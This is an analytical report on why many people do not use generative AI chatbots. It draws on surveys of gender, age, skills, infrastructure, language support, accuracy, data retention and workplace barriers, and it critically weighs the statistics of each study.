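People who already use other language software are much more likely to use chatbots. Savoldi and colleagues asked their Italian respondents about five older kinds of tool: machine translation, voice assistants, writing assistants, speech transcription and software that reads text aloud. They then estimated how chatbot use relates to age, sex, education, self-rated social and economic position, region and experience with these tools.

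The results are reported as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Of the 936 men in the sample, 810 used chatbots and 126 did not, so the odds that a man was a user were 810 to 126, or 6.4. Of the 937 women, 700 did and 237 did not, which gives odds of 3.0. Dividing the women's odds by the men's gives an odds ratio of 0.46. As percentages, 74.7% of women and 86.5% of men used chatbots, a gap of 12 percentage points. Odds ratios exaggerate differences when most people in both groups are users, so 0.46 does not mean that women were less than half as likely as men to use chatbots.

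| Groups compared | Share using chatbots | Odds ratio from the raw counts | Odds ratio between otherwise similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 74.7% and 86.5% | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Aged 65 and over and aged 18 to 34 | 61.2% and 91.8% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Graduates and non-graduates | 84.7% and 70.7% | 2.30 | 1.72 |
| Higher and lower social position | 85.9% and 78.1% | 1.71 | 1.73 |

The last column comes from the researchers' first model, which leaves out experience with older tools. The figure for graduates is lower than in the raw counts, probably because young people were more likely both to have degrees and to use chatbots. The figure for women moves further from 1. This could happen even if women in the sample had no other advantages, because odds ratios tend to move away from 1 when a model adds strong predictors such as age, including ones unrelated to sex.

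In the second model, each additional kind of tool a person had used multiplied their odds of using a chatbot by 1.86, so three more would multiply them by 6.4. Yet experience explains only a little of the other gaps. Adding it to the model changed the odds ratio from 0.40 to 0.44 for women and from 0.11 to 0.15 for people aged 65 and over.

Savoldi and colleagues think the advantage of experience accumulates, because people who have mastered one tool find the next one easier. But some people may use several tools simply because they deal with more text. A person who writes emails in two languages has a use for machine translation, a writing assistant and ChatGPT, and may not have needed experience with one to learn another.

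The German experiment has a similar pattern. Calculated from the counts published by Ulloa and colleagues, 35% of people who had used a chatbot before avoided the chatbot task, compared with 63% of those who had not. But people who had used a chatbot were also less likely to avoid the plain web search (19% compared with 40%). Practice with chatbots is very unlikely to have taught them to use a search engine, so at least part of the link between chatbot experience and avoidance reflects a general ease with computers.

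Because the Italian respondents selected themselves, the percentages in the table are far too high for Italy as a whole. The odds ratios may be less biased. If users were four times as likely as non-users to answer the questionnaire, regardless of sex, the odds for both men and women would be four times too high, but the ratio between them would still be right. The odds ratio for age would be wrong if the older respondents were unusually keen on technology, which seems likely for an online questionnaire, and the true age gap could then be larger.

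Even the fuller model scored only 0.18 on a scale where 0 means it predicts no better than the overall rate of use and 1 means it predicts perfectly. So knowing someone's age, sex, schooling and use of older software is not enough to tell whether they use a chatbot.

### Personality

Personality research so far reveals little about non-users. *Highly conscientious people might hesitate to use generative AI models* (Petrova, 2026) describes a March 2023 survey of 784 people in China by Tingjun Deng, Dake Wang and colleagues. Of the traits measured, only extraversion was directly linked to more frequent ChatGPT use. Openness and conscientiousness were linked to it indirectly, because people with these traits more often thought that using ChatGPT would impress others, and those who thought so tended to be more confident.

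Everyone in the survey had already tried ChatGPT, so its results can't show who the non-users are. Its headline finding is also doubtful, because the indirect links between conscientiousness and use were positive. Gambacorta and colleagues included non-users and found that people with more active social lives were more likely to know of generative AI and to use it, perhaps because they hear about it from more people.

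### How large is the gap between men and women?

More men than women use generative AI in nearly every survey, but the size of the gap varies widely.

| Source | People and date | Men using it | Women using it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoldi and colleagues | Italian volunteers, 2025 | 86.5% | 74.7% | 12 |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 |
| Contractor and Reyes | students at one US college, winter 2024–25 | 89.0% | 78.6% | 10 |
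| OECD | OECD countries, 2025 | – | – | 4 |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 |

The broadest estimate of the gender gap comes from a review by Katelyn Cranney, Solène Delecourt and Rembrand Koning, summarised by Ethier (2026) in *Harvard Research*. The review combines 76 sources from more than 100 countries. In the studies that report both sexes, with about 319,000 respondents, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, so the rate was 8.5 percentage points, or 22%, higher among men. The average includes early studies, done when the gap was wider.

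News reports sometimes exaggerate the differences in such results. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* covers an earlier review of 18 studies and reports that women had 22% lower odds of using generative AI across 12 of them. If half of men use it, 22% lower odds mean that 44% of women do, which makes women 12% less likely to use it, rather than the 20% in the headline.

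In the Italian study, the gap between men and women also seems to grow with age. Savoldi and colleagues estimate it at 5 points among people aged 18 to 34 and 17 points among those aged 65 and over. But their published models give women of every age the same odds ratio relative to men, which produces a wider gap wherever use is less common. Suppose that 95% of young men and 70% of older men use chatbots. With an odds ratio of 0.44, about 89% of young women and 50% of older women would use them, so the gap would be about 6 points for the young and 20 for the old. The widening is therefore mostly a consequence of the model and not a separate finding about older women.

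### Has the gap closed?

Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) concludes that the gap in overall use has closed. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who use chatbots rose by 11 points among men and 19 among women. ChatGPT is used by 44% of each group, but more men than women use Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude, and more men use chatbots daily.

The gap between men and women has certainly narrowed, but it may not have closed. Pew's margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so the remaining gap could be anywhere from 0 to 6 points, which is consistent with a gap like the one the OECD found.

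Pew's change of wording, from "ever used" to "ever use", may also have narrowed the gap between men and women. If more men than women had tried a chatbot and given it up, the new wording would shrink the gap even if no more women had started using one. But a great many men would have to have quit to account for 8 points, so most of the narrowing is probably real.

The gap between men and women is wider internationally than in the United States. Cranney, Delecourt and Koning's review of many countries found that the gap narrowed until early 2025 and then stalled, with men's rate of use about 16% higher than women's. In Pew's 2026 US survey, men's rate is only 6% higher. Some of the countries in the review may be where the United States was two years ago. Ethier reports that the three researchers expect the gap to shrink as people become familiar with the tools, but not to close by itself,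 because of obstacles at work and in society.

### Skills, confidence and occupation

A common explanation for why fewer women use generative AI is that they have less experience with technology or less confidence in using it. In the United States, 48% of men and 38% of women have heard a lot about chatbots. Among chatbot users, about 44% of men and 32% of women feel extremely or very confident. These figures are calculated from the shares of all men (22%) and all women (15%) who feel that way.

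Women with low confidence in their AI skills may not be any worse at using chatbots. Savoldi and colleagues found that AI training was associated with a smaller increase in self-rated ability among women than among men, and they cite earlier research in which women underrated their internet skills. Low confidence could still keep capable women from trying chatbots, but it may also result from not having used them.

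Men are more likely to have technical jobs, in which people come across new software sooner. But *Women Worry, Men Adopt* points out that women hold more of the clerical jobs whose tasks chatbots can help with, so occupation could either widen or narrow the gender gap in use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that among European workers, the gap grows when researchers compare men and women with the same education and experience.

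In the college survey by Contractor and Reyes, men were 10.4 percentage points more likely than women to use AI, even though respondents were nearly the same age, attended the same college and could all open a free chatbot. The gap was still 10.3 points when comparing students of the same race, year and field of study, so men's preference for fields such as computer science explained almost none of it. Only about a quarter of the college's students responded, and the gap there may have narrowed since the survey ended in February 2025.

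*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found that women were less likely than men to use generative AI even when both had the same opportunity to try it. One reason may be that women tend to do more housework and childcare, which leaves them less time to try new tools. Savoldi and colleagues mention this explanation but did not test it.

### Do women stay away because they worry more?

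In *Women Worry, Men Adopt*, Fabian Stephany and Jedrzej Duszynski of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that skills and access only partly explain the gender gap in AI use. They think women give more weight to the harm AI might do to society, and that hesitating is a reasonable response to real risks. This would fit the finding that, among Americans who don't use AI, women are more likely than men to have actively opted out.

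The researchers used a British government survey of 4,225 adults in 2023 and 4,947 in 2024. They defined frequent users as people who used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week, which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women did. They measured worry by counting how many of four risks each person named: harm to mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs.

Separate models for men and women in three age groups used worry, education, occupation and understanding of AI to predict who used generative AI frequently. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Worry contributed more to the predictions for women than for men in every age group. Among people aged 18 to 35, it was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. No model predicted very well, with scores of 0.61 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and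 1 is perfect.

Importance in a random forest has no direction. A worry that goes with *more* use improves the predictions just as much as one that goes with less. The appendix gives the rates of weekly use in 2024 among people who named each risk, and they don't fit the argument neatly:

| UK adults in 2024 | Women using it weekly | Men using it weekly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 |
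| Named mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 |
| Named data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 |
| Named the climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 |
| Named jobs | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 |

Women who worried about mental health used generative AI about as much as other women. The gender gap among people with this worry is wide because worried men used it far more than other men. Women who worried about the climate used it more than women in general. Only worries about privacy and jobs went with clearly lower use among women, and the difference was only about 3 points.

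These simple comparisons could hide a deterrent effect, because people who name a risk such as climate may be younger or better informed than those who don't. But the comparisons give little support to the idea that worry explains most of the gender gap. The study's largest gap, 45.7 points among people who worry about mental health and understand AI well, comes from many comparisons between small groups, and picking out the largest tends to exaggerate the true difference.

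The survey also questioned different people each year, so Stephany and Duszynski could not observe anyone becoming more or less worried. Instead, they compared adults aged 18 to 35 from 2023 with similar adults from 2024 who were more optimistic about AI's effects on society. Use was higher in the 2024 group by 20 points for women (from 14% to 34%) and by 16 points for men (from 22% to 38%). Only the increase for women was statistically significant, but the 4-point difference between the increases is too small to show that optimism matters more for women.

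Matching on age, sex, education and occupation can't rule out other differences between the people compared. It also can't show the direction of influence. A woman may use ChatGPT because she is optimistic about AI, or feel optimistic because ChatGPT has been useful to her. The researchers acknowledge the limits of matching and the lack of repeated interviews, and they don't claim to have found a cause.

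American data give another reason to doubt that worry keeps women from using chatbots. In 2026, according to Pew Research Center, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to harm society, and 68% of women and 58% of men thought it was advancing too quickly. Yet almost as many women as men used chatbots. Worry may still affect how often women use them, which is what the British study measured.

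## Which technological constraints keep people from using it?

Some people can't access generative AI because they lack electricity, an internet connection or a device, or because companies don't offer it in their country. Others have access, but the tools work badly in their language, are hard to use, give wrong answers or keep personal data. Lack of access affects billions of people, mostly in poorer countries. In the United States and the EU, being offline accounts for at most about a tenth of non-use, so most technological obstacles there are problems with the tools themselves.

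### Electricity, internet and devices

The main chatbots run in data centres, so a user needs a charged phone or computer and a working connection. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 2.2 billion people were offline. About 670 million had no electricity in 2023, according to the World Bank and its partners. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for taking part in the AI economy. That is far more than the number offline, so it must include people who are online but lack something else, such as digital skills.

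A slow or expensive connection can keep people who are online from using generative AI. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2025; published in *World Development* in 2026) compared countries by ChatGPT visits per internet user, so people who are offline don't affect the comparison. In March 2024, the median high-income country had 0.91 visits per internet user, 5.3 times as many as the median lower-middle-income country.

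Liu and Wang then found that, among countries with similar incomes, internet speed, 4G use, literacy and English proficiency had the strongest links to more visits. In their fullest model, a country with twice the fixed internet speed of an otherwise similar one had about 39% more visits, and one with 10 percentage points more 4G users had about 7% more. Income per head no longer predicted visits once the model included 11 such factors, which suggests that wealth matters largely through networks, schooling and the kinds of jobs people do.

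The economics blog post *Who on earth has been using generative AI?* (2026) points out that these are correlations. A country with many office workers may have both fast internet and more reasons to use ChatGPT. The Philippines, for example, has far more traffic than expected for its income, which Liu and Wang attribute to its outsourcing industry.

Lacking a computer seems to matter less than lacking a good connection. Poorer countries had more visits from phones than richer countries with similar networks and schooling.

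Microsoft estimates that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. The gap had widened since the previous quarter, according to IT之家's news report on the estimates, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

Microsoft bases these estimates on activity it records on its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population (*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). Misra, Wang and colleagues developed the measure and found in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) that it rises strongly with national income. The measure is better for comparing countries than for counting users. It gives 33.0% for the United States, although 49% of adults there told Pew that they use chatbots.

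### Price, accounts and availability

A standard chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month in the United States. In a Croatian survey of 500 people, 56% disagreed that they could afford 25 euros a month for a tool such as ChatGPT, and 20% agreed. *Who Did AI Leave Behind?* (Čavar, Brezovec and Dubreta, 2026) calls affordability the most immediate and widespread constraint in its findings.

But people don't need a subscription to use a chatbot. *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* (Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45.6% of Australian adults had recently used generative AI in 2024 and that 13.6% of these users paid for it, so about 39% of adults were using it without paying. The Croatian question measures who could buy the better version, and is weak evidence of who can start using a chatbot. Some of those who disagreed may also have meant that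 a chatbot isn't worth 25 euros to them.

Free versions usually limit how many questions people can ask the strongest model, how many files they can upload, or both. Someone who tries only a free version may therefore reject generative AI because of a weaker model. In poor countries, people may have to pay for mobile data by the megabyte, so even a free chatbot can cost them money.

Account requirements are a smaller obstacle than they used to be. OpenAI at first asked new users for a phone number, but in April 2024 it began letting people use ChatGPT without an account. Some rivals still require an account. Minimum ages, such as 13 for ChatGPT and 18 for Claude, keep out children, but most of the surveys don't include children.

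OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China, Russia or Iran, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. But China still has hundreds of millions of generative AI users, who presumably rely mostly on Chinese services. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), an update of the earlier study, found that several Chinese tools get more than 90% of their traffic from within China.

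Unavailability probably keeps more people away in countries without strong services of their own, but nobody has a good count. People there can use a virtual private network, which makes them look like users in another country. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's estimates are especially uncertain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

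### Languages with little text

A language model learns from text, and nearly half of web content is in English, the first language of about 5% of the world's population. Other major languages, such as Spanish and German, have roughly a tenth as much, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have almost none. A model has fewer examples of the grammar and vocabulary of a language with little text, and of the things its speakers write about.

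Models also break text into short pieces before processing it, and the usual methods suit English best. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many pieces in one language as in another. More pieces make answers slower and more expensive to produce.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) compares 15 models' scores on exam questions in 29 languages. The models averaged 64.6% in languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in African languages.

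Daepp and Slaughter also studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. African languages were almost absent. People rarely used any language in which models scored below about 65%, including Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English exceeded the estimated share of the population that knows English.

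These results could mean that bilingual people switch to English because the chatbot handles it better, in which case they are still users. They could also mean that people who don't know English avoid the chatbot. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only people who had at least five conversations.

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how language affects adoption. They classed each country by how much online text exists in its dominant language, then used Microsoft's measure to compare AI use across 147 economies. In countries whose language has little text, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Most of these countries are also poor, so they gave more weight to comparison countries with similar incomes, electricity supply, internet access and age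 structure.

After this adjustment, use was 2.1 percentage points lower in the countries with little text, so about two more people in every hundred there would use AI if their language were better supported. This difference is a fifth of the current rate in those countries, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the 11-point gap with other countries. Income, infrastructure and age account for most of the rest.

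The true effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.8 points. Few well-supported countries resemble the poorly supported ones, so after weighting, the comparison group provides only as much information as about 21 countries would. Misra and colleagues also tried three alternative methods, two of which gave results that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't adjust for literacy or schooling, which could produce part of the difference.

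Sorting countries by one language is also crude. Benin and Côte d'Ivoire both have many local languages and French as their official language, but the study puts Benin in the best-supported group and Côte d'Ivoire in the worst. Mistakes like this usually make a real effect look smaller, and the researchers found similar or larger effects when they classified countries differently. They conclude that language is an independent barrier. The evidence makes this likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

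Australia has the opposite pattern. There, 58.1% of people who speak a language other than English at home had used generative AI, compared with 40.5% of those who speak only English. Hegarty and colleagues suggest that people use the tools to translate or to find information in several languages. Migrants in Australia are also younger than average, which could explain some of the difference. A chatbot can remove a language barrier for someone who knows some English and speaks a well-supported language such as Mandarin.

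Language support has improved since these studies collected their data. Daepp and Slaughter think this has contributed a lot to the recent growth in use in poorer countries. Even so, only 13.4% of working-age people in Thailand used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). That is below the average for the Global South, although most Thais are online.

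### Asking and checking

People can use a chatbot without learning commands, because it takes ordinary sentences, but they have to know what it can do, give it the relevant details, notice when its answer doesn't fit what they meant, and ask again. Years of typing two or three words into a search engine have given them little practice at this. A person who types "complaint letter" gets a general template. To get a letter they can send, they have to explain what they bought, what went wrong and what they want the shop to do.

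In Croatia, 42% of respondents disagreed that they knew enough about tools like ChatGPT, and 28% agreed. A smaller share, 26%, said they would find it difficult to master the tools without help, while 44% disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average need for help was 1.8 among people aged 15 to 24 and 3.2 among those aged 55 and over. It was 3.3 among people who never use the tools and 2.1 among those who use them often.

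Čavar and colleagues conclude that people's answers differ more with practice than with age or sex, because frequency of use was the best predictor of most answers. Practice probably builds confidence. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out that people who find the tools easy go on to use them more.

Difficulty with reading and writing can also keep people from using chatbots, since most people use them by typing. In the Australian survey, which included people who had never been online, only 4.2% of those who had left school in Year 10, at about 16, had recently used generative AI. Among Australians aged 65 to 74, the figure was 15.5%. Many people who left school early are older, however, and the published figures don't separate the effect of schooling from that of age.

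Older people may also have trouble with small text, crowded screens and menus that move after an update. Using a chatbot by voice avoids some of these problems, but a long spoken answer is harder to check than a written one.

Generative AI can help disabled people, but it can also be hard for them to use. In *"I look at it as the king of knowledge"*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI, which describes photographs. The tools helped them in daily life, but some features were hard to use without sight. They also had difficulty checking for mistakes, since a blind person can't look at a photograph to see whether the description is right. All 19 were users, and the large surveys described above don't report use by disability, so it is unknown how many disabled people such problems keep from using generative AI.

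Sighted people have a similar problem checking answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule usually doesn't know the rule, so they can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right. Many chatbots now link to web pages, but reading those pages uses up some of the time saved. A person who expects to check everything may reasonably decide that a search engine is quicker.

### Wrong answers

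Models state false things partly because they are trained to predict the next piece of text. This makes them very good at things that follow a pattern, such as spelling and grammar. But a little-known person's birthday follows no pattern, and a model may not have retained it if it appeared only once in training. The model can still produce a date, because its training text included many sentences in which a date comes next.

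*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. It also attributes them partly to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give no points for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing, as a student does in a multiple-choice exam.

Developers can train models to guess less, and some have gone much further than others. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, looks at the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Its figures from October and November 2026 differ widely:

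| Model | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't get right, not of all its answers. If two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers and declines to answer 38. The rate doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right, so a model with a higher rate could still get more of them right. The questions are also harder than most of what people ask.

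A study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025 is a better guide to how chatbots handle everyday questions. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. These rates probably overstate how often chatbots are wrong now, because companies have since replaced those models and news is a hard subject that changes daily.

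Many non-users say they don't trust chatbots to be accurate. How well this distrust matches current performance depends on the model and the task. It is a good reason not to rely on an unchecked answer about a medicine from a model that often guesses, but a weaker reason not to have a chatbot shorten a letter, since the writer can see whether the meaning has changed. The distrust is not simply out of date, because some of the most capable models of late 2026 still guess about half the time when they don't have the answer, and a newcomer can't easily tell which ones do.

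### What companies keep

Non-users' worries about their data match the default settings of the main services fairly well. Under its late-2025 terms, OpenAI could train its models on conversations from free and individual paid accounts unless the user opted out. It kept conversations until the user deleted them, then normally erased them within 30 days.

Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default. Human reviewers read some of them, and Google could keep those for up to three years. In 2025, Anthropic began asking Claude users whether it could train its models on their conversations, with the switch already set to accept. It kept conversations for up to five years if users accepted and normally for 30 days if they refused. Neither company trained on conversations from business accounts by default.

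Users can prevent most training on their conversations, but only if they know that the opt-out setting exists. Opting out doesn't stop a company from storing what they type. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The order to keep new conversations ended that September.

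People concerned about privacy can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer, and their words never leave that computer. This requires a fairly powerful computer and some technical skill, so it mainly helps people who have no trouble operating the tools. For most others, the practical choice is to keep sensitive matters out of the conversation. That works well for a recipe but badly for a question about a diagnosis or a debt, where a useful answer depends on personal details.

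### Skills or access?

Ford and Ford argue that the gap in AI use among Americans is "a human capital problem, not an access problem". If so, subsidies for devices and broadband would do little to increase use. Their argument rests partly on a comparison of metropolitan areas, which usually have better networks, with the rest of the country. If poor connections kept people from using AI, use should be higher in metropolitan areas. In the raw figures it was, at 59.5% compared with 54.5% elsewhere. Among people of similar age, income, education and other characteristics, the difference shrank to 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The Croatian survey likewise found no difference by city size in how people rated their knowledge, their need for help or what they could afford.

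However, metropolitan residence is a poor measure of access in this survey. Only 52% of Americans count as metropolitan in the analysis, but about 86% live in metropolitan areas as the federal government defines them. The non-metropolitan group must include many people in towns and cities with good broadband, so the comparison may miss a disadvantage in remote areas.

The survey also took place online, so it left out the people most likely to lack access. But only about one American adult in twenty doesn't use the internet, according to Pew. Even if none of them use chatbots, they make up about a tenth of the 51% of adults who don't. So Ford and Ford are probably right that lack of an internet connection isn't the main reason Americans don't use generative AI.

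Ford and Ford's evidence that skills are the cause is weaker, because the survey didn't measure skills. They infer the importance of skills from the higher use among younger and better-educated people, but these people are also more likely to have essays to write or office work to do. The difference by income is also hard to interpret. Households earning $50,000 to $75,000 were about 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than the poorest ones, even with the same education. Better devices or jobs that involve more writing could each explain part of that.

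Internet access matters in low-income countries. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 23% of people there were online in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Even among internet users, 24% in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries, according to Liu and colleagues. Together, these figures imply that about 23% of all people in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with less than 0.2% in low-income countries. Internet access accounts for a fourfold difference, and use among people already online accounts for a further 34-fold difference.

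Even among internet users, people in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. This estimate is based on website traffic and misses people who use generative AI inside other apps, such as WhatsApp, so the real gap may be smaller.

People counted as online have very different levels of access, though, from a shared phone with data bought an hour at a time to fibre at home. Part of the 34-fold difference therefore still reflects access, and the rest presumably reflects language, literacy and the kind of work people do. If everyone in low-income countries went online and used ChatGPT at the same rate as those already connected, 99% of them would still not use it.

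## Why do workers who expect to save time still not use it?

Many workers do not use generative AI even for tasks they think it would let them finish in half the time. In a large Danish study, most of them said they needed training or that their employer restricted the tools. Telling workers how much time they could save did not make them use ChatGPT more over the next two weeks. Use is much higher where employers encourage it, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the encouragement.

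### What Danish workers expected and what they planned

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, which can write to every Dane through a digital mailbox. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they invited about 100,000 people in 11 occupations to a survey, and about 18,000 completed it. They chose occupations in which ChatGPT could halve the time needed for at least one task: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of earnings, wealth, education and past jobs.

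Humlum and Vestergaard report in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* that 41% of the workers they studied had used ChatGPT for work. The share ranged from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisers. Nearly everyone had heard of ChatGPT, so lack of awareness explains almost none of the non-use. The results cover ChatGPT's first year, and Humlum told PsyPost that the differences between groups could narrow or widen later.

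Each worker considered six typical tasks from their occupation and said whether ChatGPT could halve the time each task took. On average, workers thought it could for about a third of their own tasks. Yet they planned to use ChatGPT within two weeks for only about 23% of the tasks they thought it could speed up this much. Part of the reason is that they didn't expect to do about a fifth of these tasks at all in that period. Leaving those out raises the share to about 29%.

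People who had never used ChatGPT expected it to halve their time on 30.6% of tasks, nearly the same share as people who had used it (32.6%). But those who had never used it planned to use it for only 3.3% of the tasks they expected it to speed up this much, compared with 36.3% for those who had.

Workers who expect to save time but don't use ChatGPT fit poorly with the technology acceptance model, in which perceived usefulness is the main influence on use. Humlum and Vestergaard found a correlation of only 0.27 between expecting a large time saving in a task and planning to use ChatGPT for it, far below the correlations Davis reported in 1989. The comparison is rough because yes-or-no answers about single tasks tend to produce lower correlations than Davis's rating scales. Still, many of these non-users clearly saw a use for ChatGPT.

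### Differences between colleagues

Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 12 points between colleagues in the same workplace with similar tasks, so differences in workplace and tasks explain only about a quarter of it. Women expected to save time in as many tasks as men, but they were less sure of their estimates. Allowing for this uncertainty narrows the gap by only another point or so. This gender gap was much wider than the one Pew found among American adults in 2026, when far more people had tried a chatbot.

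Workers ten years older than their colleagues were about 7 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT. Years of schooling and school grades hardly mattered among workers in the same occupation, although education makes a large difference in the general population. People with more schooling may therefore use generative AI more partly because they have jobs where it is useful.

### The barriers workers reported

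Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers why they didn't intend to use ChatGPT for an upcoming task that they thought it could speed up. Workers could give several reasons. The most common were a need for training (42%) and restrictions by their employer (36%). Fewer than 9% feared being replaced by ChatGPT or becoming dependent on it.

The barriers varied widely by occupation. The table's second column gives the share of time-saving tasks for which workers didn't plan to use ChatGPT, and the other columns give their reasons.

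| Occupation | Didn't plan to use it | Need training | Employer restricts use | Data confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 82% | 33% | 61% | 20% |
| Legal professionals | 67% | 38% | 46% | 43% |
| Accountants | 65% | 58% | 32% | 30% |
| Teachers | 61% | 66% | 5% | 18% |
| Journalists | 48% | 61% | 15% | 21% |
| Software developers | 35% | 25% | 48% | 27% |

Employers restricted ChatGPT most in jobs that involve sensitive information. Few teachers faced restrictions, but two thirds of those who held back from using ChatGPT wanted training. Some reasons were common in only a few jobs. About 24% of the teachers and journalists who held back said that ChatGPT would make their work less enjoyable, and 24% of customer support staff feared being replaced.

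Women more often cited a need for training (48%, compared with 37% of men), while men more often cited employers' restrictions (41%, compared with 30% of women) and data confidentiality (31%, compared with 26%). Part of the difference reflects the different jobs men and women do. When Humlum and Vestergaard gave every occupation equal weight, the share of women who cited training fell from 48% to 45%.

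The demand for training is surprising for a tool that accepts instructions in ordinary sentences. It was much more common among people who had never used ChatGPT (51%) than among those who had (about 30%), so some people who asked for training may have been expressing a reluctance to try the tool. Danes' familiarity with workplace courses doesn't seem to explain the demand, because people in workplaces that had provided more training in 2022 were no more likely to ask for it.

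More men than women signed up for the survey's information sheets on using ChatGPT in their jobs, according to Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?*. Women who said they needed training may have wanted more than a sheet, such as a course during working hours. Or saying they needed training may partly have been a way to put off using ChatGPT.

### The information experiment

Workers might also hold back because they underestimate what ChatGPT can do. To test this, Humlum and Vestergaard waited until respondents had rated their six tasks, then randomly split about 12,000 of them into two groups. Respondents in one group saw their own ratings next to expert ratings of the same tasks, with a sentence or two explaining each. Those in the other group saw only a summary of their own ratings. The expert ratings came from a GPT model, and the researchers checked them against their own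 judgement and that of industry specialists.

Seeing the experts' ratings closed about 15% of the gap between those ratings and people's estimates of their own time savings, and more than half of this change remained two weeks later. But it had no clear effect on how many tasks people planned to use ChatGPT for. Among the roughly 4,000 people who also answered the follow-up survey, those who had seen the ratings had not used ChatGPT more than the others.

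Women's estimates moved more than twice as far towards the experts' as men's did (22% compared with 9%). Women also became slightly more likely to plan to use ChatGPT, but they didn't use it more either. The gender gap is therefore unlikely to result from women ignoring evidence that the tool is useful.

The experiment rules out a large effect from this kind of information, but not a small one. The margins of error suggest that even workers who had underrated ChatGPT on every task are unlikely to have raised their use by more than about three percentage points. The information changed beliefs only modestly, and beliefs were only weakly related to use to begin with, so we would expect little change in use even if beliefs do matter. Watching a colleague finish a familiar job in half the time might persuade people more than reading a rating.

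Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that the barriers workers reported, or similar ones, keep people from using ChatGPT. Their experiment's result is consistent with this, but the experiment didn't provide training or lift restrictions, so it can't show which barrier matters. Habit could produce the same result. A person who has written reports the same way for 20 years may accept that ChatGPT would be faster and still start the next report as usual.

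### What employers do

By late 2024 most of the restrictions had gone. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces, in the same 11 occupations. About 43% said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it allowed them to, and only 6% said it prohibited them. Where employers encouraged use, 83% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 21% used one daily, compared with 47% and 8% in workplaces without encouragement.

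The gaps between groups were also smaller in workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The gender gap was 5 points instead of 12, and the age gap was about 40% smaller. Where workers had received training, the gender gap was 3.6 points. But encouragement without training may not narrow the gender gap in frequent use, which was possibly even wider where employers only encouraged chatbots.

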